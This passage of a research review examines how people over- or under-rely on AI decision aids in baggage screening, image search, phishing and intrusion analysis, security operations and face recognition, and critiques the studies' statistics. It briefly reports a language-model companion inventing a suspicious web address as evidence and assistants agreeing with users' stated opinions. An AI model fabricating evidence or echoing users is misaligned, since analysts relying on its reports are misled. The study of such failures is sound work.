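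An AI classifier for this work typically draws a box around anything it takes for a target, and leaves the image unmarked if it finds nothing. The advice therefore steers where people look as well as what they conclude. It can go wrong in three ways. With a missed target, there is something to find but no box. With a false mark, there is nothing to find, but a box surrounds some harmless object. With a mark in the wrong place, the image does contain a target, but the box surrounds something else. (Baggage researchers call this last error a miscue, and Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied it with working airport screeners.)

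A person can check a false mark by looking inside the box, but she has to search the whole image to catch a target the AI missed. She has to do this as if she had no AI, even though the absence of a box suggests there is nothing there. "Harmless" labels put analysts in the phishing trial in much the same position.

### Why an accurate classifier makes its own misses rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes this effect in baggage screening to a shift in how people tend to respond. A screener who almost never sees a weapon becomes more willing to answer that there isn't one. Many airports counter this by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners how many they caught.

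A classifier can make the problem worse by making banned items rarer among the bags it leaves unmarked. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bags contain a banned item, and that a classifier marks 90 of these and a tenth of the harmless bags. The 8,920 unmarked bags then contain the ten items it missed, or about one in every 900 bags, compared with one in 100 before. A better classifier that marked 99 of the items and the same number of harmless bags would leave one item among 8,911 unmarked bags.

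### Missed targets and false marks in a letter search

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on this at Sandia, the laboratory behind the document study. The 1,435 participants left after exclusions were all online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw 120 cloudy grey images of ten letter-like shapes and said whether one of the shapes was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar, as the other shapes had off-centre crossbars. Of the 120 images, 72 contained a T. The researchers drew the boxes themselves so they could choose the errors, but told workers that the boxes came from an algorithm that wasn't always right.

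In the first experiment, 37 people worked without boxes. They found 74% of the targets and correctly judged about 90% of the images without targets. In the second, 208 people had boxes that were correct 50% to 95% of the time, with the three kinds of error equally common. The table shows three of the six accuracy levels. The values in the column on unmarked images follow from the experiment's design.

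| Accuracy of the boxes | Unmarked images that contained a target | Missed targets that people found | False marks that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 of 48 | 66% | 94% |
| 80% | 8 of 48 | 67% | 97% |
| 90% | 4 of 48 | 52% | 89% |

When the AI missed a target, people using it were less likely to find that target than people working without AI. The harm may be greater than the table shows, because everyone in the second experiment had a "master" qualification for reliable work, while the unaided group did not need one. Unaided masters would probably have found more than that group's 74%. False marks did little harm, though participants rejected fewer of them when the boxes were 95% correct than when they were 50% correct.

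The 1,190 workers in the other three experiments did not need the qualification, and they did much worse. In the third experiment, workers found only about 39% of the targets that the boxes missed, averaged over all conditions. Part of the drop from 74% comes from differences in who was excluded. Matzen and colleagues removed anyone who scored below 60% or failed several attention checks. Careless workers score below 60% without boxes, and the unaided experiment lost 21 of its 58 participants. When the boxes are mostly right, a worker can pass by copying them, and the later experiments lost only about 13% of their participants. But even if a quarter of the remaining workers copied the boxes and found none of the targets the boxes missed, the rest would have found only about half of those targets.

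False marks affected these workers very unevenly. In the fourth experiment, people who had 70% accurate boxes and a general instruction to do their best rejected 41% of the false marks on average. The standard deviation was 48 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so nearly everyone must have rejected almost all of the false marks or almost none. This fits the response times in the third experiment, where people who wrongly accepted a false mark answered faster than those who rejected it. Response times did not differ in this way for missed targets, which suggests that many people did search the unmarked image but gave up too early or overlooked the target.

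So false marks mostly catch people who don't check, while missed targets also catch people who do.

Matzen and colleagues conclude that even boxes that are right half the time improve overall accuracy, from 80% without boxes to 87% with them. However, that comparison is between masters and ordinary workers. A harder test is to compare people with someone who answers "present" whenever there is a box and "absent" otherwise. That person would be correct more often than the boxes are, because when an image contains a target, even a box in the wrong place leads to the correct answer.

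| Accuracy of the boxes | Following every box | Masters (second experiment) | Ordinary workers (fourth and fifth experiments, average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 83% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 88% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 92% |

At every level, Masters did better than they would have by following every box without looking at the letters. The ordinary workers did hardly any better than that, and at 90% they did slightly worse.

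### Does a better model make people worse at catching its errors?

Matzen and colleagues expected people to overlook more errors as the boxes improved, because of the prevalence effect and growing complacency. Stites and colleagues had made the same argument about documents without testing it. The results support this argument only inconsistently. In the second experiment, the share of false marks people rejected fell by a statistically significant amount, but Matzen and colleagues describe the decline in the share of missed targets they found as little or none. In the third, some groups saw only one kind of error. As accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the share of missed targets these groups found fell from 48% to 37%, and the share of false marks they rejected fell from 78% to 64%, but the effect of accuracy was not significant. In the fourth and fifth experiments, accuracy had no significant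 effect on the share of missed targets people found, and where it affected how they handled false marks, they rejected a larger share with the better boxes.

The rarity of targets also can't explain most of the harm. In the group where the AI's only errors were missed targets and its boxes were 70% accurate, more than 40% of the unmarked images contained a target, yet people found fewer than half of those targets. They seem to have treated a missing box as evidence that there was no target, or as permission to search less carefully, even when the AI's misses were common.

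The mix of errors also mattered. When two thirds of the errors were misses, people found 46% of the misses if the boxes were 70% accurate but only 26% if they were 90% accurate. When two thirds were false marks, people rejected 58% of the false marks at 70% accuracy and 89% at 90%. Matzen and colleagues suggest that people stay alert when they can see a model's mistakes but have no reason to doubt it when they can't.

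In the second experiment, when the boxes were 50% accurate, people who afterwards overestimated the model's accuracy had been right in 67% of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Matzen and colleagues take this as a sign that the first group relied on the boxes too heavily. But people who miss errors will think there were few, so the high estimates could be a result of the misses rather than their cause.

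### Telling people which errors matter

The fourth and fifth experiments changed only the instructions. In the fourth, which had 303 participants, the researchers told one group that images with a target mattered most, a second that images without a target mattered most, and a third to do its best on everything. The second group found more of the missed targets than the third, by 51% to 28% at 70% accuracy, 36% to 20% at 80%, and 38% to 30% at 90%. Matzen and colleagues think the second group's instruction helped because it drew attention to images without a box, where the missed targets were.

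In the fifth experiment, with 300 people, the researchers warned one group that the model might miss targets and asked them to look out for this. That group found only about 31% of the targets the model missed, no better than groups given other warnings. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation for the fourth experiment, because the warning directed people's attention to the same unmarked images. People given a general warning about all kinds of model error did better than people told to do their best, both on missed targets (37% against 26%, averaged over the three accuracy levels) and on false marks. Even with the most successful instruction, though, people found far fewer targets than the unaided group.

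### Cooling towers

Many real targets are less clearly defined than a centred T. Sandia therefore repeated the search with photographs, in which online workers looked for large curved cooling towers among windmills, smokestacks and steam plumes. They searched some images unaided and others with simulated boxes that were right 80% of the time. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (2022) reports that the aid and each kind of error had different effects in the two tasks. In the letter search, the aid raised accuracy on images with and without a target. In *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) reported that the aid lowered accuracy on images without a target in the cooling tower search.

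False marks caused that fall. Looking inside the box is a quick check only for someone who knows what a cooling tower looks like, and many of these workers apparently did not. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues also found in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that novices relied on the model more than experts did on the hardest images, which is sensible if the novices had no idea of the answer.

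By contrast, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) report in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that misplaced marks seemed to do less harm here than in the letter search. This is probably an artefact of the question, because participants only had to say whether the image contained a tower. Somebody who mistook a boxed smokestack for the tower would still correctly answer "yes". An analyst who had to report which building was the cooling tower would be wrong if they made the same mistake.

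A misplaced box can distract people even when they search properly. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, 2020) reports an earlier version of the letter task, which compared several ways of displaying the advice. Misplaced boxes cut the share of targets found from 74% to about 68%. Leaving a target unmarked did no harm in that experiment, as people still found 75% of the unmarked targets. The harm from an unmarked target therefore varies, and it may depend on the display and on how hard people are trying.

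Sandia also gave the cooling tower task to a few of its own experts on the nuclear fuel cycle. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that correct boxes helped these experts and wrong boxes didn't make them less accurate than they were with no boxes. The researchers describe this as a small case study, and a test with so few people could easily miss a moderate effect.

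Based on this work, Gastelum and colleagues recommend that developers adjust safeguards models to produce more false marks and fewer misses, because people correct false marks more easily, a colleague can dismiss those that get through, and a miss may be hard to correct later. They add that people will ignore a model that produces too many false marks. Baggage researchers have studied more closely how many is too many.

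### Baggage screening under time pressure

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested an aid of the kind that Sandia recommends, which marked almost every bag with a weapon but also many without one. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Each person judged 120 images without the aid and 120 with it. The aid put a green or red frame around the whole image and did not show where a weapon might be. In each block of 60 images, it missed one threat and gave eight false alarms, so it was right 85% of the time. Participants saw the full image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched. Half had 10 seconds per image and half had 5.

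The aid lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%. The published averages imply that people caught about 90% of the threats with or without the aid, but their accuracy on harmless bags fell from about 87% to 83%. Their ability to tell threats from harmless bags did not change significantly. They became more willing to call a bag a threat, as one would expect with an aid that flags too many bags. Rieger and colleagues point out that people were already slightly more accurate than the aid, so they had little to gain from it.

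Shorter time limits cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because people missed more threats, but did not make them more dependent on the aid. Rieger and colleagues note that some earlier studies found greater dependence under much harsher time pressure.

The mouse records show that people with the aid stopped searching harmless bags sooner and uncovered less of them. This saves time when the green frame is right. The experiment can't measure how much harm stopping early does when the frame is wrong, because the aid missed only two threats per person.

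### When screeners stop believing the alarm

Participants in that experiment believed false alarms too readily. Professional screeners can make the opposite mistake. If a system raises many false alarms, operators start to ignore it, even when it is right. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, a form of under-reliance.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated X-ray task with automated explosives detection. They varied how well the system separated bombs from harmless items, measured by d-prime, and its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were correct. A system with a high d-prime helped a lot where screeners did less well unaided, but only a little where they already did well. Screeners followed the alarms less often when a smaller share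 of them were correct. When the system gave false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and had a positive predictive value of 0.3, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

An alarm is most useful when a bomb is hard to see, because the screener then has little else to go on. But if seven in ten alarms have been false, she may reasonably take her failure to see anything as a sign that this one is false too.

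Whether a screener is wrong to ignore an alarm depends on her goal. At a positive predictive value of 0.3, and with no other information, she would be right 70% of the time if she dismissed every alarm. If she wants to be right as often as possible, she should follow alarms only when more than half are correct. But if a missed bomb does more than 2.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary bag search (0.7 ÷ 0.3), she should follow every alarm, and a missed bomb does far more harm than that. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when the positive predictive value is below 0.5. That seems right, because below that point trying to be right as often as possible conflicts with the purpose of the job.

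The predictive value of an alarm depends on the base rate as well as on the machine. If one bag in 10,000 held a bomb, a detector that caught 90% of bombs and gave false alarms on 20% of other bags would raise more than 2,000 false alarms for each true one. Even with false alarms on only 1% of bags, there would be about 111. The 122 screeners ignored half of the difficult true alarms even though a larger share of their alarms were true than in these examples.

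Inspectors can be tempted to rely too much on a model that misses less contraband than they do. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of security inspectors and a contraband detection model on 33,819 images from actual inspections, with an expert's second judgement as the truth. The inspectors missed 9.7% of the items they should have rejected, and the model missed 3.9%. However, the model wrongly rejected about 20% of the harmless images, compared with 5% for the inspectors.

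In 5,313 cases the model rejected an image that the inspector cleared. The inspector was right in 4,473 of them, or 84%. An inspector who always dismissed the model's alarms when she saw nothing herself would therefore usually be right, but she would miss contraband in the other 840 cases. These counts compare two sets of decisions and don't measure how one influenced the other. They may also understate the misses, because the expert's review lists no images of contraband that both the inspector and the model cleared. If their errors were independent, one would expect about 38 such images, and more if both tended to miss the same items.

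One possible remedy is to tell screeners how confident the system is in each alarm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared plain "danger" and "safe" messages with a graded version that added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. The 18 graduate students did about equally well with both when the system was 70% or 80% accurate. At 90%, they reached a d-prime of about 2.8 with plain messages, above the system's own 2.56, but only 1.87 with graded messages. Perhaps the less certain labels encouraged people to overrule a system that was usually right. However, each accuracy group had only six people, and Zhou excluded one participant for scoring below the system, which makes it easier to conclude that people improve on it.

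### Skewed training data and neglected base rates

The calculations above assume that people take base rates into account, but they often don't. Base rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and a test catches 80% of cancers but also flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer. Many people, including doctors, guess a much higher percentage.

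A classifier can have a related fault. If its training data contain too many examples of one class and too few of another (class imbalance), it will favour the larger class. Von Felten and colleagues tested how the two faults combine. They asked 46 laypeople to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, from ten symptoms that could fit any of the three. Each participant used two classifiers, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases, and gave a first answer before seeing each recommendation.

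With the skewed classifier, people were worse at following advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, while with the balanced one they improved over time. The skewed classifier also strengthened people's own neglect of the base rates, which the balanced one could reduce. The measure of neglect is debatable, because Von Felten and colleagues inferred it from how often people chose each disease. Someone who picks all three equally often may instead be guessing because the symptoms are uninformative.

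The direction of the skew matters in security work. The dengue classifier's training data overrepresented a rare disease, so it would tend to raise false alarms, as would a baggage system trained mostly on bags containing weapons. A system trained on ordinary traffic with hardly any attacks would instead tend to label attacks harmless. Its users would see few obvious mistakes, and the letter experiments suggest that they would also search less carefully for the ones it made.

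The professional screeners disbelieved the alarms, even though base rate neglect should make people believe alarms too readily. One explanation is that the screeners had experienced the false alarms one by one, while the doctors were reasoning from percentages.

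## Language-model assistants for phishing, intrusion and alert decisions

The classifiers in the earlier experiments gave a label, sometimes with a short justification, and people could only accept or reject it. An assistant built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, also answers questions. An analyst can ask why an email looks suspicious, object to the answer and ask again. The assistant's replies are fluent and may sound certain even when they are wrong.

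The assistant's advice also depends on how the analyst words her question. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested language-model assistants on two security tasks at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In pilot tests, the models tended to agree with what participants already thought, so for the main experiment the researchers told the models to analyse each case independently. Some participants still included their own view in the question. One asked whether an email could be phishing and added that it didn't look suspicious. If the assistant just repeats that view, the analyst may take its answer as independent support for her own opinion.

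Follow-up questions might expose an assistant's wrong answer, but they can also lead it to change a correct answer. In a small study outside security, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer during a conversation, either by chance or in response to the user's messages. Asking follow-up questions did not make participants more accurate.

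Many working analysts use these assistants for routine work rather than for verdicts. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions in ten months, mostly for tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports the views of 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Most of them rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks, and over-reliance was one of their main worries.

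### Precision and recall with an assistant

Tariq and colleagues gave 34 people from varied backgrounds six emails, three of them phishing. Each person judged three emails alone and three with an assistant, in random order. In the second task, intrusion detection, 24 people decided whether records of network traffic came from an attack or from normal use. Each judged two records alone and then two with an assistant. All had computer-science backgrounds and were studying or researching cybersecurity, but none was a professional analyst or had done the task before.

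The table gives precision and recall for spotting attacks.

| | Assistant alone | People alone | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing, recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion, precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion, recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

People did better with the assistant on every measure, but the improvements amount to very few decisions. The aided recall for phishing is consistent with people catching 49 of 52 phishing emails, and at the unaided rate they would have caught about 47. For intrusions, the aided figure is consistent with 18 of 24, compared with 14 expected at the unaided rate. Tariq and colleagues report no significance test for these differences.

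The larger gain, on intrusions, may also come from practice. Everyone did the unaided half first because the researchers wanted to avoid tiring people with a demanding task. In the phishing task, where the order varied, people improved during the session whichever half came first. With so few records per person, a slightly easier intrusion in the second half would also look like a benefit of the assistant.

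Tariq and colleagues had told the assistant to treat every record as an intrusion until the evidence showed otherwise, and they think this caution helped. But on its own, the assistant flagged only one of the four records and missed one of the two intrusions.

The phishing assistant also performed differently in conversation than when tested alone. Alone, it called five of the six emails phishing, including two of the three legitimate ones. If it had given participants the same verdicts, about a third of its answers would have been wrong. Instead, 9% of its replies to participants were wrong and 12% were inconclusive. The difference may have come from the users' questions or from chance, but in either case testing the model without a user did not accurately predict the advice people received.

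The assistants used GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2, both from 2023. Current models would probably make fewer errors on these items, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current tools. The way people respond to a confident answer may have changed less.

### Definite wording and abandoned answers

The researchers classed 49% of the phishing assistant's replies as definite, such as "I can confidently say this is not a phishing email". Participants were more likely to follow these, with odds about 4.8 times those for tentative replies (β = 1.57 in log-odds, e^1.57 ≈ 4.8, p = 0.026). For example, if people followed half of the tentative replies, they would follow about 83% of the definite ones.

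The wording may not have caused all of this. The assistant probably sounded more definite about obvious emails, where people would have reached the same answer anyway. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to show people the same verdict on the same email, worded definitely for some and tentatively for others.

Tariq and colleagues also counted how people's answers changed after they consulted the assistant:

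| First answer, advice and response | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then switched to correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong, then ignored correct advice | 8 | 6 |
| Right, then switched to wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

Relative AI reliance, the rate at which people with a wrong first answer accepted correct advice, was therefore 0.64 for phishing and 0.70 for intrusions. Relative self-reliance can't be calculated because Tariq and colleagues don't report how many people kept a right answer against wrong advice.

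People made eight harmful switches and 28 useful ones, but the assistant gave them little wrong advice to follow. In the intrusion task, 13% of its answers were wrong, or about six in 48 sessions. Taken at face value, the figures mean that people gave up a right answer in five of those six cases. The precision and recall figures imply 11 wrong final answers in these sessions, so wrong advice would account for nearly half of them. Five in six is a high rate of over-reliance, but six cases are far too few to estimate the rate precisely.

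Tariq and colleagues say that confident but wrong replies led people astray, and that people sometimes ignored correct replies because they sounded cautious. They don't report how many of the eight harmful replies were definite, so the evidence that confident wording makes people abandon right answers is weaker than the evidence that people tend to follow it. One participant, who was not an expert, admitted that the AI had changed their mind easily. Another thought a record was an intrusion and decided to ignore the assistant's verdict that it was normal, after noticing that the assistant's own explanation pointed out suspicious features.

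### Hard questions and unknown advice

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, describe a similar mix of benefit and harm among master's students with cybersecurity backgrounds, though the evidence of harm is weaker. They gave two focus groups the same six tasks, modelled on a professional certification exam. Eleven students worked unaided and ten could use any language model. The researchers don't report assigning students at random, and the unaided students were on average more than four years older.

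Students with a model did better on the routine tasks. The gap was widest on a legitimate email, which 88% of them correctly judged harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group. The students with a model also ranked passwords by strength more accurately.

Results on the hard tasks were mixed. Several students with a model chose automated responses or decoy systems when the right answer was to share threat intelligence with other organisations. They also tended to recommend redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks on previously unknown software flaws, where it helps little.

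Pekaric and colleagues suggest that fluent but wrong output misled these students. That is plausible, but they don't report what the models answered. A student who chose the wrong defence could have followed wrong advice, ignored correct advice, or not asked a model at all, since students did not use one for every question. Their errors on hard tasks therefore don't measure over-reliance.

They also argue that students with low psychological resilience, measured by a questionnaire about recovering from stress, are more easily misled. In the group with models, resilience had a rank correlation of 0.92 with overall accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. On the hard tasks, where bad advice was expected to cause the errors, the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because there were only ten students and their resilience scores had a standard deviation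 of 0.9 on a scale from 6 to 30.

The similarity of the students' answers may matter more for security teams. In the group with models, 90% recommended password managers, 90% recommended a second login step, and some of the unaided group's ideas, such as logging in by fingerprint, never came up. Teams often rely on a second analyst to catch the first one's mistakes, which works less well if both have asked the same model.

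### Four ways of explaining an alert

If fluent arguments can mislead people, another kind of explanation might help them notice errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Every alert came with an AI recommendation, and each kind of explanation appeared with four alerts.

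| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Trust score (0–100) | Changed first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 54 | 12% |
| Written rationale, two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 63 | 18% |
| Counterfactual: what would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 71 | 19% |
| Confidence display with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 78 | 23% |

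A counterfactual explanation might be that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. People found these explanations the most tiring, but they were more accurate with them than with a confidence display or a written rationale alone. The combined display did about as well as the counterfactuals.

These results don't show that any style helped people reject bad advice, because Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right or give separate results for correct and wrong recommendations. If the AI was right 90% of the time, someone who always followed it would be 90% accurate, which is higher than the average for any of the four styles. The better explanations may just have led people to follow a usually correct AI more often. Trust rose in the same order as accuracy, which fits that reading.

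Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but a questionnaire about how much people trust a system doesn't measure whether the system deserves their trust. Rajhans also calls changes of mind "justified", although the definition counts any change, including one from right to wrong. Rajhans reports that novices relied too much on written rationales but gives no figures for this.

The small sample adds further uncertainty. Participants made 96 decisions with each style, so the 17-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst styles amounts to about 16 decisions. Rajhans varied the order of the styles but doesn't say whether the same alerts appeared with each one. No participants worked without the AI. Rajhans describes the paper's recommendations as preliminary, and works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

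### An AI companion in a working operations centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a study of analysts working on real alerts. Two doctoral students joined the security operations centre of a large university for 14 months and built an assistant, which the researchers call a companion. When an analyst gives it a ticket (the record of an alert), it looks up the addresses and devices involved and drafts a report with evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst edits or replaces the draft, then closes the ticket.

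Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used the companion on 108 tickets of their own choosing. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets. The centre's managers allowed only their more experienced staff to use the companion, to reduce the risk that analysts would miss its errors.

At first the companion reported its lookup results as text. The results were correct, but analysts wouldn't accept them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. In the first four weeks, analysts used the companion on only three tickets. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which the model could not fabricate because it produced only text. In the final four weeks, analysts used the companion on nearly half of the centre's tickets. They kept at least some screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets after the change, and added their own images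 to 51 of the 108 tickets overall.

A real screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. One alert concerned a computer that had contacted a harmless website that some password-stealing programs also use. The alert linked to a page about one such program as background, and the companion treated the program as though it were on the computer. It looked the program up in a malware database, where the entry would be real but irrelevant. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

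Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets, or 91%, but agreed with its verdict on only 72. They deleted the recommended action on 34. The counts that Banstola and colleagues publish allow a full comparison of the verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
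| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts did not approve everything, but 34 of their 36 changes made the verdict less serious, and none overturned a "benign" verdict. In Microsoft's phishing trial, wrong "harmless" labels caused most of the damage. The 38 tickets with a "benign" verdict may all have been benign, as most alerts are. But nobody independently checked the closed tickets, and the table would look the same if some were missed attacks.

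The downgraded tickets raise the same problem. Fifteen of them were alerts about a service that lets outsiders reach a private computer. Analysts had good reason to overrule the companion because they knew that students on campus often set up this service, and the companion lacked this information. But at least one hacking group also uses the service to control infected machines. An analyst who closes these alerts out of habit will nearly always be right, but will also dismiss the alert for a real attack if one occurs.

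The companion invented evidence at least once, naming a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, so they rarely asked the kind of question that exposed this error.

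The researchers had the raw lookup results and recorded only one such invention in the 108 tickets, which is somewhat reassuring about made-up evidence. It doesn't rule out wrong conclusions from real evidence, or relevant evidence that the companion never looked for. Whether such errors reached closed tickets is unknown. Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo some tickets. The 38 "benign" ones would be a good place to start, provided the new analysts couldn't see the drafts.

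Analysts could also rewrite the companion's standing instructions, including which checks it made and when it stopped looking. With instructions they had written themselves, the median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues see the closer match as a benefit, and it does save editing. But if an analyst habitually skips a check, the assistant may now skip it too, and their agreement will then be weak evidence that either is right. By the end, one of the heaviest users said they didn't work tickets without the companion.

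### Observed errors and planted errors

None of the four studies isolates the effect of wrong advice. Researchers can isolate that effect only by deciding which cases receive wrong advice, as Bono did in the phishing trial.

| Study | Did the researchers choose which advice was wrong? | What the published results show about wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tariq and colleagues | No | How many people dropped a right answer for it, but not how many resisted |
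| Pekaric and colleagues | No | Nothing directly, because the models' answers are missing |
| Rajhans | Not reported | Nothing directly, because results for correct and wrong advice are combined |
| Banstola and colleagues | No | Some errors that analysts caught, but not how many they accepted |

It is harder for researchers to plant an error in a conversation than in a classifier's label, because the assistant may correct itself when the user asks a question. One solution, from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), is to instruct the model to argue for a fixed position, which can be a wrong one.

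Experiments outside security suggest that discussion can expose a model's error but doesn't always do so. In an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025), when a model's guess was wrong, people who saw arguments along with the guess were more accurate than people who saw no arguments. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with false information planted in a model's replies. Some participants hesitated over it and asked follow-up questions but still used it.

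## Face recognition in passport checks and police work

Face recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares two sets to get a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator chose, the software reports a match. An airport gate compares a traveller's face only with the photograph in her passport. Passport offices and police forces also search whole databases for a face. The software then returns either a single match or a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. A person decides whether any of them is the individual in question.

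The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition software to search existing passport photos for the faces of new applicants, according to *Improving face identification with specialist teams*. If staff find an applicant's face in somebody else's passport, they may have caught a fraud, and if they overlook it, the applicant may get a second identity. In police work, the worse error is to accept the software's false match between two different people, because an innocent person may go to jail.

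### Why false matches look right

The software returns the faces with the highest scores, so its wrong matches usually look a lot like the person sought. A larger database makes this worse because it is more likely to contain a lookalike. A system run by a Florida sheriff's office holds about 40 million photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Even if only one pair of strangers in a million scored above the match threshold, a search of the whole database would return about 40 wrong photographs.

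Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how often people catch false matches when they aren't shown the algorithm's decision. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,100 people and selected pairs of strangers that each algorithm would wrongly match. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, nine of strangers and three of the same person.

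The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that pass only a loose threshold (one that lets through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers). They accepted 21% of the false matches that also pass a strict threshold of one in 100,000. The share of errors accepted thus more than doubled, while detection fell from about 91% to 79%. The paper's discussion says that detection rates fell by more than half, which these figures don't support.

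A strict threshold still lets fewer errors through in total. Among a million pairs of strangers, a threshold of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and people who performed like these volunteers would accept about 90 of them. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept two or three. Tightening the threshold is therefore worthwhile, but an organisation should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the false matches that remain.

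Some algorithms also made errors that were easier to spot. At the strict threshold, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from the two best algorithms on this measure and 29% of those from the worst (calculated from the published statistics). But each figure depends on only three pairs of faces, so one pair of unusually close lookalikes could explain much of the gap.

### Passport officers, students and specialist examiners

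White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport officers on a close copy of their job. Each participant saw 180 application photographs, each with a list of eight candidates that the office's software had picked from more than a million passports. In half the lists, the researchers had replaced one candidate with an older photograph of the applicant, usually taken six to ten years earlier. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that they weren't there.

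| Group | People | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Passport officers who check lists as part of their work | 24 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | 30.9% |

Somebody who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% and caught no fraud. The officers were no better than people who had never done the job, though they weren't guessing, because picking the right face out of eight by luck is unlikely.

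They had worked at the passport office for 8.2 years on average and checked about 60 lists a day. Their accuracy was not significantly related to how long they had worked there. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an office could gain more by testing its staff and giving this task to the best scorers than by waiting for staff to gain experience. A year earlier, the same research group had found a similar pattern in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), where passport officers comparing photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

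The specialists received more training and spent much of their day comparing faces in detail. They missed as many true matches as the other groups but chose the wrong face much less often, which protects innocent people. But there were only seven specialists, and White and colleagues can't say whether training made them better. The office had no formal selection test, but people naturally good at matching faces may have been more likely to move into the role and stay.

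White and colleagues' experiment shows how weak the human check can be before a label starts to influence it. It didn't measure over-reliance, because the lists did not say that any candidate was the applicant, and nobody can search a million passports unaided for comparison. In earlier studies, where people had picked the candidates from small collections, error rates were about 30%. White and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the years between photographs. But ageing can't explain the errors on lists that didn't contain the applicant, which suggests that the software's lookalikes were harder to reject.

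Officers may also miss more at work than they did in the test, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear (the prevalence effect). White and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one application in 400 is fraudulent.

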